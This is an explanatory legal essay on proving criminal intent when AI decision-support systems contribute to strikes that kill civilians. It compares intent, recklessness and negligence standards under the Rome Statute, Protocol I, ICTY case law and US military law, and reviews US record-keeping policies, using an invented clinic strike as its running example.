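# Proving Criminal Intent After AI-Assisted Strikes That Harm Civilians

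## What must be proved after a strike, and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan attacks. When one of those attacks kills civilians, prosecutors charging someone with a war crime must prove what that person did and what they intended, knew or disregarded while doing it. Lawyers call this state of mind the mental element, or mens rea. It was hard to prove long before armed forces used software in targeting. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that listed people as targets in Gaza, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 have intensified a dispute over whether AI makes it even harder to prove.

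### Violations and war crimes

International humanitarian law governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules usually matter after a strike. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires parties to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians.

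When soldiers break one of these rules, their state is responsible. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that a state is responsible when an act or omission breaches an international obligation and is attributable to the state. Generally, nobody has to show that a particular officer was at fault, though an individual rule may require it.

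War crimes are a narrower category, limited to serious violations. Under current law the defendant must be a human, not a machine, and the prosecution must prove the mental element as well as the act. The degree of intent or knowledge required varies with the crime and the treaty. Under Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, individual criminal responsibility does not affect the responsibility of states, so the state, an individual, both or neither may be responsible for a strike.

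State responsibility and individual criminal liability differ most over precautions. An officer who fails to use available information to verify a target may well put the state in breach of its obligations. Yet, as Bo and colleagues point out, no war-crimes provision makes that failure a crime in itself. At most, prosecutors can use it as part of the circumstantial evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

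Lawyers disagree about whether every mistaken attack on civilians is a violation. Abhimanyu Jain argues that an honest and reasonable targeting mistake breaks no rule. Gaeta and Bo, in their *Introduction* to the 2023 journal issue that carried Jain's article, are not fully persuaded, because the ban on attacking civilians has express exceptions that do not include mistake, and the general law of state responsibility does not list error as an excuse. On their reading, a state is responsible even if its pilots bombed a hospital in good faith.

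The law is clearer for an individual defendant. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it removes the mental element the crime requires. An officer who relied on a computer's wrong recommendation will usually plead mistake of fact.

### How sure a court must be

At the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. United Nations commissions of inquiry generally use a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", which roughly means enough reliable information for a careful person to conclude that something happened. The Rome Statute uses the same phrase for issuing an arrest warrant, which comes before trial. A UN finding of reasonable grounds to believe that a war crime took place is therefore weak evidence that any given officer would be convicted.

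Commanders rarely announce an intention to kill civilians, and judges may not hold an accused person's silence against them, so intent must usually be inferred. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), a guide for judges on what each offence consists of, expressly allows judges to infer intent and knowledge from the relevant facts and circumstances. In a targeting case, these might include the reports the officer had received, the time spent on the decision, and what the officer did on learning who had died.

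The high standard of proof applies to the inference too, so the court must acquit if an innocent explanation remains reasonable. AI gives the defence a new innocent explanation, that the officer trusted the system. It may also give the prosecution new circumstantial evidence in the form of computer records.

### The steps of a strike

Targeting doctrine differs between militaries. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published versions into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and repeat. A finer division is more useful for questions about a person's state of mind, because different people often act at each step.

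A decision-support system is software that gathers data, proposes or ranks targets, or helps plan a strike that a person then approves. It can be used at nearly every point in that process.

| Step | What people do | What a decision-support system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Analysts gather imagery, intercepted communications and reports | Filter and flag items in a volume of data no team could read |
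| Nominating a target | Staff put a person or building on a target list | Propose and rank candidates, for example by matching someone's habits to those of known suspects |
| Verifying | An analyst checks that the target is military and the information current | Display the supporting data, or only part of them |
| Estimating civilian harm | Planners work out who is nearby and choose a weapon | Map nearby infrastructure, estimate damage, suggest a munition |
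| Legal review | A legal adviser tests the plan against the law | Supply much of the file that the adviser reads |
| Approval | A commander authorises the strike | Present targets in order of priority |
| Attack | A crew or operator releases the weapon | Track the target and send an alert when it reaches a given place |
| Assessment | Staff examine the damage and any reports of civilian harm | Detect damage in images taken afterwards |

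Blanchard and Bruun regard the use of AI to set overall objectives as more of an aspiration at present, but they cite reports of systems already nominating and prioritising targets. The word "AI" also covers different kinds of system, and the differences matter to a court. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and both from AI inside a weapon. An analyst using software that picks vehicles out of a photograph still has to decide what the vehicles mean, whereas software that nominates a building gives the analyst a conclusion. The analyst's state of mind then depends partly on how much that conclusion deserved to be believed.

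The Israeli military says it uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, before corroboration and review by legal advisers, according to an article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal. Even if this is accurate, AI still influences the later decisions, because its output at the nomination stage shapes what the verifier, the lawyer and the commander look at. Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on AI early in the targeting cycle can make it harder to work out afterwards how a decision to use force was made.

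The later checks also protect civilians only if people carry them out properly. Speed makes that less likely, and so does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary information. In the worst case that Blanchard and Bruun describe, the operator passively approves whatever the decision-support system produces, and the system in effect functions as an autonomous weapon.

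A true autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. It is used only in the attack step. The user makes the legal assessment before switching it on, often without knowing which object it will hit or when. A prosecutor therefore has to ask what the user foresaw for a type of target in a certain area over a certain time. With a decision-support system, a person approves a strike on a specific target, such as a building, so the prosecutor asks what that person believed about that target.

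Some equipment can run in either a manual or an automatic mode. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. An investigator has to find out which mode was on.

### The example strike

The example strike is an invented case. No armed force carried it out.

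A decision-support system recommends a building as a military target, with a score of 87%. It relies on imagery that is 14 months old, which a small warning on the screen marks as old. An analyst approves the recommendation after 40 seconds, and a commander then approves it in a batch of 60. The building is a clinic, and the strike kills 22 civilians.

There is already a serious argument against the state. The imagery was fourteen months old, which is a long time for a building in a war zone, and somebody should have looked for newer pictures unless nothing better was feasible. The case against any individual is much weaker. The facts don't establish whether the analyst noticed the warning or had studied the building earlier. The 87% might be the probability that the building is military or only a measure of its resemblance to past targets, and the analyst might have mistaken one for the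 other. The commander may have known how old the imagery was, or may have seen only 60 lines on a list. Any of these details could determine whether the strike was a crime or a tragic error.

### Two different gaps

Much writing on military AI warns of a "gap" in accountability. This can mean either that no human had the mental element for harm that a machine helped to cause (a responsibility gap), or that someone may have had it but the available evidence is not enough to prove it (a gap in proof). The example strike can illustrate either gap, depending on what the missing facts are.

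- Responsibility gap: the analyst, the commander and the developers all sincerely believed that the building was a military store. Every record survives and every witness tells the truth, and there is still no guilty mind to find.
- Gap in proof: the analyst read the warning, suspected that the building was a clinic, and approved it anyway. Nobody kept a copy of what the screen displayed, and the analyst denies having seen any warning.

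The two cases look the same from outside because nobody goes to prison in either, but they need different remedies. Better records would only confirm the responsibility gap. Closing it would take a change in the law, such as a crime for which negligence is enough. In the gap-in-proof case, the analyst's conduct may be criminal under existing law, but the prosecutor lacks a screenshot to prove it.

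Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that decision-support systems are opening an "accountability chasm". In their opening hypothetical, a system flags a building as a weapons store from its size, heat signature and activity patterns. Missiles hit it within minutes, and it turns out to have been a shelter for displaced families. They ask whether criminal responsibility falls on the programmers, the procurement officers, the operators, the commanders or their superiors. The hypothetical does not provide enough information to answer, because it leaves out what any of these people knew. The case might involve a responsibility gap, a gap in proof, or an ordinary crime that nobody has investigated yet.

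Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* makes the strongest form of the claim. It argues that AI leaves the basis of a targeting decision unknowable to the commanders who authorise it, the lawyers who assess it and the courts that might judge it. This conflates the gap in what commanders can know, which concerns whether they had a guilty mind, with the gap in what courts can know, which concerns evidence.

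A criminal court needs to know the analyst's reasons, and those are not inside the model. Machine learning often lets users see what went in and what came out but not how the system got from one to the other. Judges can still examine the state of mind of an analyst who approved a target knowing they had no means to check it. That state of mind may be incriminating, and judges don't need to reconstruct how the software scored a rooftop to assess it. Opacity is a greater obstacle on the narrower question of whether the analyst could have spotted the error, and it also makes a design defect harder to tell from misuse.

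### Compared with what?

Whether AI widens either gap depends on the comparison. The fairer one is with the same strike planned by people alone, since any real targeting process looks bad against an ideal in which every decision leaves a full record. The record for strikes planned by people is poor, and its problems predate AI. Critics whose work Bo and colleagues review complain that internal military investigators have inadequate recordings or none, prefer military to civilian sources, and follow no standard procedure. Some reviewers found investigators too ready to attribute civilian deaths to regrettable accidents. Outside investigators mostly depend on whatever the state agrees to hand over.

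Experts disagree about whether autonomy makes intent harder or easier to prove. In the discussions and literature that Bo and colleagues draw on, some argue that harm traced to complex code is harder to connect with any human's intent. Others argue that intent is easier to show because users set the conditions under which a weapon attacks, and those settings are evidence of what the users wanted. This second argument suits autonomous weapons better than decision support, where the recommendation is not the user's own plan. The United Kingdom made a more useful point for decision support at a UN meeting in 2018, when it said that automatic recording might improve accountability. It might, provided that the system keeps an audit log (a time-stamped record of what it received, showed and recommended, and of what its users did) and that investigators can obtain it.

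If the example strike had involved no software, an analyst would have leafed through a folder of the same 14-month-old photographs and told a colleague that the building looked right, and the commander would have signed a list. Probably nobody could say afterwards whether the analyst had spent 40 seconds on it or an hour, so the AI version leaves better evidence of how long the review took. It leaves worse evidence of why the building was chosen, because in the version without software a person picked it out, and a prosecutor can ask that person why. A planning staff working by hand might also never have put 60 targets in front of one commander at once, in which case some of the strikes being compared would not have happened without the software.

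## Choosing the crime and the mental standard that goes with it

A prosecutor can make use of the record that the analyst spent 40 seconds on the clinic only after identifying the charge, because the charge determines what the record has to prove. On the same facts, the example strike might be no crime under the Rome Statute, a war crime under Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions), and a neglect of duty under American military law. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk of causing the harm, is enough for a war crime.

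### The main charges

In a war between states, the most likely charges come from Article 8 of the Rome Statute and Article 85 of Protocol I. The Protocol calls its most serious violations "grave breaches" and classifies them as war crimes.

| Provision | What the accused did | What the accused had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(i) | Directed an attack against the civilian population, or against civilians taking no direct part in hostilities | Intended those civilians to be the object of the attack |
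| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(ii) | Directed an attack against civilian objects | Intended those civilian objects to be the object of the attack |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | Launched an attack that would cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage anticipated | Launched it intentionally, knowing that it would cause harm on that scale |
| Protocol I, Article 85(3)(a) | Made the civilian population or individual civilians the object of attack, causing death or serious injury | Acted wilfully |
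| Protocol I, Article 85(3)(b) | Launched an indiscriminate attack affecting civilians or civilian objects, causing death or serious injury | Acted wilfully, and knew that the attack would cause excessive harm |

The charge closest to the example strike is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, that is, objects which are not military objectives", in the International Criminal Court's statute. Clinics and schools also have their own charge in Article 8(2)(b)(ix), which covers hospitals, places where the sick and wounded are collected, and buildings dedicated to education, among others. That charge describes the wrong more accurately but is no easier to prove, because the accused must still have intended to attack such a building.

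Bo and colleagues point out that the Rome Statute's crimes of attacking civilians or civilian objects are crimes of conduct, so a charge can succeed even if nobody dies, whereas Protocol I requires death or serious injury, so the prosecutor must also prove what caused it. This difference matters little here because the example strike killed 22 people. It matters more that Protocol I's Article 85(3)(a) protects people but not buildings. A prosecutor using it would have to show that whoever attacked the clinic made the people inside the object of the attack.

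The type of war also limits the choice. The Rome Statute's separate list of war crimes for conflicts that are not between states includes attacks on civilians and on hospitals and schools, but it has no general charge for attacking civilian objects and none for clearly excessive harm. If a government bombs a rebel-held town and the prosecutor can prove only that a commander knew the civilian deaths would be grossly out of proportion, the Statute has no charge equivalent to the one for wars between states.

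Excessive harm is the wrong charge for most mistaken strikes because it is meant for attacks on real military targets. Rona argues in *The Iranian School Strike* that proportionality does not apply when the whole premise of the attack is a mistake, because the attacker weighed no civilian harm against the expected advantage. Excessive harm would be the natural charge if the building in the example strike had been a weapons store with a clinic upstairs and the commander had known about the clinic.

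Excessive harm would still be a difficult charge to prove. Normally, prosecutors need not show that the accused personally judged their own conduct to be, for example, "inhumane" or "severe". The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* makes an exception for excessive harm, in a footnote requiring that the perpetrator make the value judgement. If this were taken literally, judges would have to acquit a commander who knew that 22 patients would die but never considered whether that was too many. The same footnote requires any evaluation of that judgement to be based on the information the commander had at the time. It is unclear how judges would combine the two requirements. The Yugoslavia tribunal made its first real attempt to apply proportionality to a set of attacks in the Gotovina case, but the appeals chamber overturned the judgment without explaining how courts should do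 it.

### Is an indiscriminate attack a crime in itself?

International humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military target. But neither the Rome Statute nor Protocol I contains a matching crime that could be used to charge someone who barely checked what they were bombing. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a war crime. Article 85(3)(b) of Protocol I does use the words "indiscriminate attack", but it covers only an attacker who knows that the civilian harm will be excessive.

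Rona, who worked on drafting the *Elements of Crimes* for the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes indiscriminate attacks among the violations that the drafters made criminal. Bo and colleagues say that neither treaty defines a specific crime of indiscriminate attack, and the text of Article 8 supports them. They may disagree less than it seems, since some indiscriminate attacks will also satisfy one of the listed charges.

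The label fits the example strike badly anyway. According to Rona, prosecutors normally use it for attackers who are indifferent to what they hit, whereas the analyst approved one particular building. Bo and colleagues summarise a broader definition from scholarship and case law, under which an attack can be indiscriminate because the attacker failed to seek precise information about the target. That definition comes much closer to fitting the 14-month-old imagery, but it also comes close to punishing a failure to take precautions, which the Rome Statute's drafters deliberately left out. Rona says they thought the standard too vague to send anyone to prison for.

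### Intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default mental element, "intent and knowledge", which applies unless another provision replaces it. Its meaning varies with the part of the crime in question:

- Conduct: the person means to engage in it.
- A consequence: the person means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
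- A circumstance: the person is aware that it exists.

In the example strike, approving the target is the conduct, the 22 deaths are the consequence, and the fact that the building was a clinic is the circumstance. The analyst meant to approve the target, and anyone who approves a strike on a building expects people inside it to die. The case therefore depends on the circumstance, and specifically on what the analyst believed about whether the building was a clinic.

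Article 30 requires awareness, so the accused must have known, not merely suspected, that the building was civilian. A prosecutor might argue instead that the analyst intended to hit the building, the building was civilian, and therefore the analyst intended to hit a civilian object. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* doesn't entirely rule this out, because it requires only that the perpetrator "intended such civilian objects to be the object of the attack". But the argument would make a criminal of every pilot who bombs a civilian building after mistaking it in good faith for a military one, and it would make Article 30's awareness requirement redundant.

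Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reviews the Court's decisions and concludes that its judges have generally required a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome. The review cites the 2009 decision on the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba and the 2012 judgment against Thomas Lubanga, both leaders of Congolese armed groups. For people who commit a crime under a common plan, the judges have used the phrase "virtually certain". Neither case involved an air strike or software, so future judges could distinguish them, though they would need a reason to do so. Many scholars also read Article 30 as excluding recklessness.

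A prosecutor's best opening is the phrase "unless otherwise provided" in Article 30. Article 8 has its own word, "intentionally", and lawyers dispute whether it means the same as intent under Article 30. If it doesn't, it might cover what civil-law countries call dolus eventualis, which means foreseeing that a result is likely and going ahead while accepting it. Bo and colleagues explain that this reading would cover a user who accepted a high probability that an attack would unlawfully hit civilians.

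A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court who can prove only recklessness should expect to lose, for two reasons. First, the drafters of the Court's *Elements of Crimes* wrote in a lower standard where they wanted one. Someone who misuses a flag of truce is guilty if they "should have known" that the use was prohibited and knew that it "could" result in death or serious injury. A comment by the lawyer Knut Dörmann, reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, describes an element of this kind as designed to lower the Article 30 threshold. The drafters put no such words into the crimes of attacking civilians or civilian objects. Second, Article 22 of the Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

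### "Wilfully" at the Yugoslavia tribunal

Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court for crimes committed in the wars there, gave it a wider meaning. In an early step, the Delalić judgment of 1998, the judges required some form of intention but allowed a court to infer it from the circumstances, including "the taking of an excessive risk which demonstrates recklessness" (quoted in Kumar (2026), *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). The case concerned the treatment of detainees in a prison camp. A guard who beats a prisoner knows who the victim is, so Delalić is weak authority on mistakes about a target.

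The Galić case is much closer. Stanislav Galić commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, and prosecutors accused him of a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. His lawyers blamed civilian casualties on legitimate military activity, targeting errors and stray bullets, according to the judgment summary published by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). That defence would also suit a modern targeting case. A majority of the trial judges convicted him in 2003 and held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. They found that one attack on a largely residential neighbourhood was at least indiscriminate and that the attackers had carried it out recklessly.

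Coco cites the appeal in Galić and the 2008 appeal judgment in the case of Pavle Strugar as later judgments that kept the rule. The tribunal's settled formula is that the perpetrator must act consciously and with intent, which includes recklessness but not negligence. This formula closely follows the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Protocol I, in which wilfulness covers a person who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, where the person's mind is not on the act or its consequences.

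Galić applies only imperfectly to the example strike. The judges heard 171 witnesses and could look for a pattern over many months of shelling and sniping. Repeated hits on civilians make it hard for a gunner to keep blaming stray rounds. A prosecutor with one bombed clinic has no such pattern and must show from the circumstances of a single approval that the analyst saw the risk.

The wider reading applies only to Article 85(3)(a). Article 85(3)(b), on indiscriminate attacks, expressly requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive, so recklessness about the number of deaths is not enough even under Protocol I.

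### The dispute over recklessness

Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues for a broad rule that covers recklessness as well as intent. The Red Cross study of customary law, which aims to set out the rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty, defines wilful war crimes as those committed intentionally or recklessly. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took the same view in 1999, giving the example of an attacker who shells a town without meaning to kill civilians but at a high and unjustifiable risk of doing so. William Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, used a slightly narrower definition in 2004, saying that "wilful" includes "a high degree of recklessness". Kumar acknowledges that experts don't all agree.

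The best argument on this side is that a criminal standard requiring knowledge rewards people for not looking when they have a duty to look. Under that standard, an analyst who suspects that a building is a clinic is legally safer approving the strike at once than opening the newer photographs, because the photographs might turn suspicion into knowledge.

By contrast, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a targeting error caused by stale database entries falls well short of "intentionally" attacking a civilian object if nobody in the chain knew what the building was. That argument is persuasive under the Rome Statute, but it largely fails to answer the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of "wilfully". Just Security and Kumar are therefore, to some extent, applying different law to the same kind of error.

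A more general objection concerns proportionality. Commanders know that almost any attack in a town might kill civilians, and the law permits some of those deaths when the military advantage is great enough. If knowingly running such a risk amounts to wilfully attacking civilians, prosecutors could charge ordinary incidental deaths as direct attacks without proving that the harm was excessive. Supporters can reply that recklessness requires an unjustified risk, but judges would then have to decide what was justified, and so would again be deciding proportionality, without the safeguards the treaties attach to it.

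This objection is strong against Cassese's example, where the danger is to bystanders, but much weaker when the risk is that the target itself is civilian. Military advantage can't make it lawful to bomb a clinic that isn't being used for military purposes, so punishing someone who consciously took the risk that the target was such a clinic wouldn't disturb the rule on incidental harm. Protocol I and the tribunal's case law seem to support a conviction here. The Rome Statute probably doesn't, but under its Article 10, its definitions don't limit the development of international law elsewhere.

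Neither position helps a prosecutor who cannot show that the accused was aware of the risk. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, but it still requires that awareness.

### Which mistakes excuse

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant only if it negates the mental element of the crime charged, so the same false belief can be a defense to one charge but irrelevant to another.

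If the analyst sincerely believed that the clinic was a military store, the analyst did not intend to attack a civilian object, so the charges of attacking civilians, civilian objects and hospitals would fail. If the building really was a military store, but a planner wrongly believed that nobody lived nearby, the planner lacked the knowledge needed for the excessive-harm charge. The charges for attacking civilians would fail regardless of the planner's mistake, because the attack was aimed at a military target.

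A commander might instead know that the building is a clinic but think that treating wounded enemy soldiers makes it a lawful target. This is a mistake of law, and Article 32 does not excuse a commander merely for not knowing that such attacks are criminal. The defence would argue that the commander did not intend to attack an object that was "not a military objective", and so lacked the mental element. A court would probably reject this argument because the commander knew every fact that made the building a clinic, but the wording leaves some room for it.

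Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who foolishly took a score of 87% as proof has the same defence to an intentional crime as one who studied the file for a week before making the same mistake. By contrast, the crime of misusing a flag of truce has a "should have known" test, so a careless mistake about whether the use was prohibited is no excuse. The drafters did not write that test into the crime of attacking civilians.

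The unreasonableness of a claimed belief still matters as evidence, because the more absurd the belief, the less likely judges are to accept that anyone held it. An analyst who says that a building with a red cross on its roof looked like an ammunition dump will have trouble being believed, even if a computer recommended the strike. Article 30 doesn't mention wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding a fact one suspects to be true, and a strict reading of "awareness" may not cover it.

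A mistaken belief excuses less under a recklessness standard. An analyst who mistakenly thought the building was probably military, but saw a serious chance that it wasn't, may still be guilty. Under a negligence standard, which covers failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, only a reasonable mistake fully excuses.

### Charges under national law

These treaties matter mostly indirectly for American personnel. The United States has not ratified Protocol I. Rona notes that neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the Court has no jurisdiction over the Minab strike. Prosecutors would more likely bring any charge in an American court, or in another country that tries war crimes regardless of where they happened.

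The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American service members, contains no list of war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. Kumar reports that the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Rachel VanLandingham complain that a soldier who killed a spouse in Los Angeles and one who killed a prisoner in Iraq would face the same murder charge. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who usually doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, agrees that these offences fit targeting decisions very badly.

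American military law also interprets "willfully" more narrowly. It generally means that a person acted deliberately, knowing what they were doing and intending the conduct or the result, so recklessness is not enough. An analyst whom a tribunal like the one in Galić might convict could therefore be innocent of the equivalent offence under American military law. Kumar points out that the American interpretation would not protect that analyst from a court applying international law.

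Another possible charge is under the War Crimes Act, a federal statute that covers civilians as well as soldiers, but it excludes collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack. Rona tries to avoid the difficulty of proving intent by using the Act's reference to the Hague Regulations of 1907. Article 27 of the Regulations requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings as far as possible. On Rona's reading, this makes a failure to take precautions a war crime under American law. Article 27 doesn't list schools, so Rona has to argue that a school is a building dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. A clinic is an easier case because the article names hospitals and places where the sick and wounded are collected. Rona's theory doesn't settle what mental element a court would require, and a judge may be reluctant to convict someone of a war crime for carelessness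 based on a 1907 rule about sieges and bombardments.

The most practical American charge is probably dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the military code. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Just Security favours this charge after a database error because it requires no intent to hit a civilian object. American military law defines simple negligence as failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in similar circumstances. Failing to read a warning about old imagery fits that definition fairly well.

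Article 92, however, applies only to uniformed service members, so it does not cover a civilian analyst or a contractor's engineer. The prosecutor must also tie the neglected duty to a particular person. Even then, the conviction is for doing a job badly, which relatives of 22 dead patients may not regard as a verdict on the killing.

Ireland's *Geneva Conventions (Amendment) Act, 1998* reproduces Protocol I in a schedule and amends the section of Irish law that deals with grave breaches. An Irish prosecutor should therefore be able to start from the Protocol's word "wilfully" and ask the judge to read it as the Yugoslavia tribunal did. The judge might decline, but a prosecutor before an American court-martial would not have the same basis for this argument.

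Some countries also punish certain war crimes committed negligently, as Bo and colleagues report. In others, failing to seek precise information about a target may lead only to disciplinary or administrative measures. A foreign court applying its ordinary law of murder or manslaughter would also have to consider combatant immunity, which protects lawful fighters from domestic prosecution for violence that complies with international humanitarian law.

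### The example strike under four standards

The table applies when the accused is the analyst or the commander, charged for their own decision. Separate rules govern a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes and the liability of people who assist a crime. "Purpose" and "near-certain knowledge" are the two forms of intent in Article 30.

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | Where it could support a conviction | Do the known facts suffice? |
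|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The accused wanted to hit a clinic or the civilians in it | Rome Statute, Protocol I and national law | No. Nothing suggests that either of them wanted this. |
| Near-certain knowledge | The accused was practically sure that the building was a clinic | Rome Statute, Protocol I and most national laws | No. The system recommended the building as military, and nothing shows that either of them knew better. |
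| Recklessness | The accused saw a real risk that the building was civilian and approved the strike without a good reason for taking that risk | Protocol I as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it; probably not the Rome Statute | Not yet. The warning was on the analyst's screen, but nothing shows that the analyst read it. What the commander knew is unclear. |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful person in the same job would have noticed the risk and checked | Article 92 for American service members, and some other national laws; neither treaty | Probably for the analyst, if there was time to check or newer imagery was available. Uncertain for the commander. |

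Further evidence could change the recklessness row more easily than any other. If the analyst had complained to a colleague in a message that the picture was more than a year old, the prosecutor would have good evidence that the analyst knew the information was stale. That still wouldn't be enough, because old imagery of a desert bunker creates little danger of hitting a clinic. The prosecutor would also need to show that the analyst understood what might have changed in this particular place, and that a further check was possible before the attack.

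The score could hurt the defence as well as help it. If the analyst took 87% to be the probability that the building was military, they accepted a 13% chance that it was not. That falls far short of the awareness that Article 30 requires, but the analyst still knew of the risk and, having approved the strike in 40 seconds, seems to have done little to reduce it. If the analyst thought the figure measured only resemblance to earlier targets, it is much weaker evidence of how likely they believed a mistake to be.

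Whether the commander was even negligent depends on how the headquarters divided the work. Approving 60 targets together may have been reasonable if the commander's job was to confirm that others had completed their checks, but it would be much harder to defend if the commander had a personal duty to review the evidence for each target.

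## Who must keep the records, and who can demand them

In the example strike, a copy of the screen or a log of what the analyst opened might show whether the analyst noticed the warning. States have a clear duty to investigate suspected war crimes, but no treaty on the laws of war expressly requires them to create or keep records like these. Most newer policies on military AI cover how engineers build a system rather than what it displayed before a particular attack.

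### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require every state to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Article 86 of Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. Under Article 87, commanders must report breaches to the competent authorities and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

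States outside Protocol I, such as the United States, have a similar duty. The Red Cross study of customary law concludes that all states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces or on their territory. Members of the International Criminal Court have a further incentive to investigate, because the Court does not take up a case while a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

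None of these rules lists the evidence that a state must gather. States decide for themselves how to repress violations and what counts as "sufficient" evidence for a charge, according to a Just Security article on AI and war-crimes investigations. In 2019, the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, tried to fill some of this gap with guidelines on investigating violations, which advise armed forces to record their operations routinely. The Red Cross's advice, as Just Security reports it, is to "use all feasible means" to collect and preserve evidence. This advice isn't binding, but "feasible" requires more for software than for a bombed building, because the log is on the attacker's own servers, whereas investigators may be unable to reach the building for months.

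Timing is a bigger problem because the duty to investigate begins with a suspicion, and a headquarters may not learn for weeks that the building it hit was a clinic. If the software overwrites its logs every few days, the evidence will be gone before anyone has a duty to look for it.

The law also treats destroying evidence much more harshly than failing to create it. Under Article 70 of the Rome Statute, anyone who intentionally destroys evidence in a case before the Court faces up to five years in prison. No matching offence covers an armed force that buys software that cannot save what its users saw.

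### American policy on weapons and AI

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Their technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This falls short of a duty to keep logs, because engineers could arguably comply by making the software open to inspection without storing what it showed an operator on a given day. The directive also requires the Pentagon's director of testing to set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. These data are meant for monitoring how well the weapon works, though they might also help an investigator.

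The system in the example strike probably falls outside the directive, because the directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". A prosecutor could argue that the targeting software and the missile form a single weapon system, especially if the software sends coordinates directly to the missile. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, favours treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, but says this would require a new definition.

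The "traceable" principle, one of five ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020, applies more widely, to all of the department's AI. Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". In the clinic case, such documents might show what the 87% score measured and whether anyone had explained this to analysts, but they would not show what the analyst did during those 40 seconds.

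These policies are changing, so investigators will have to check which version applied on the day of a strike. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update, so the 2023 text was in force when the missiles hit Minab. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

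The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's policy on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. It ordered a replacement policy with "implementation and reporting requirements", and a classified annex. The new policy could include a duty to log how people use AI, but the memorandum does not require one. The memorandum's paragraph on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but does not cover foreign civilians killed in strikes.

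### American records of civilian harm

Instruction 3000.17, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), is more useful. It applies to American operations that use force, however secret, so it covers strikes planned with decision-support software. Commands must assess reports that an operation killed or injured civilians, and they must archive the results. The minimum data include:

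- the date, place and type of operation
- details such as the target, the munition, and whether staff planned the strike in advance or at short notice
- the units and platforms involved
- the estimated deaths and injuries, and any lessons or follow-up action.

The list doesn't include the software's recommendation, the name of the person who approved it or the length of the review. An officer could complete every field for the clinic, and a prosecutor would still learn nothing about anyone's state of mind.

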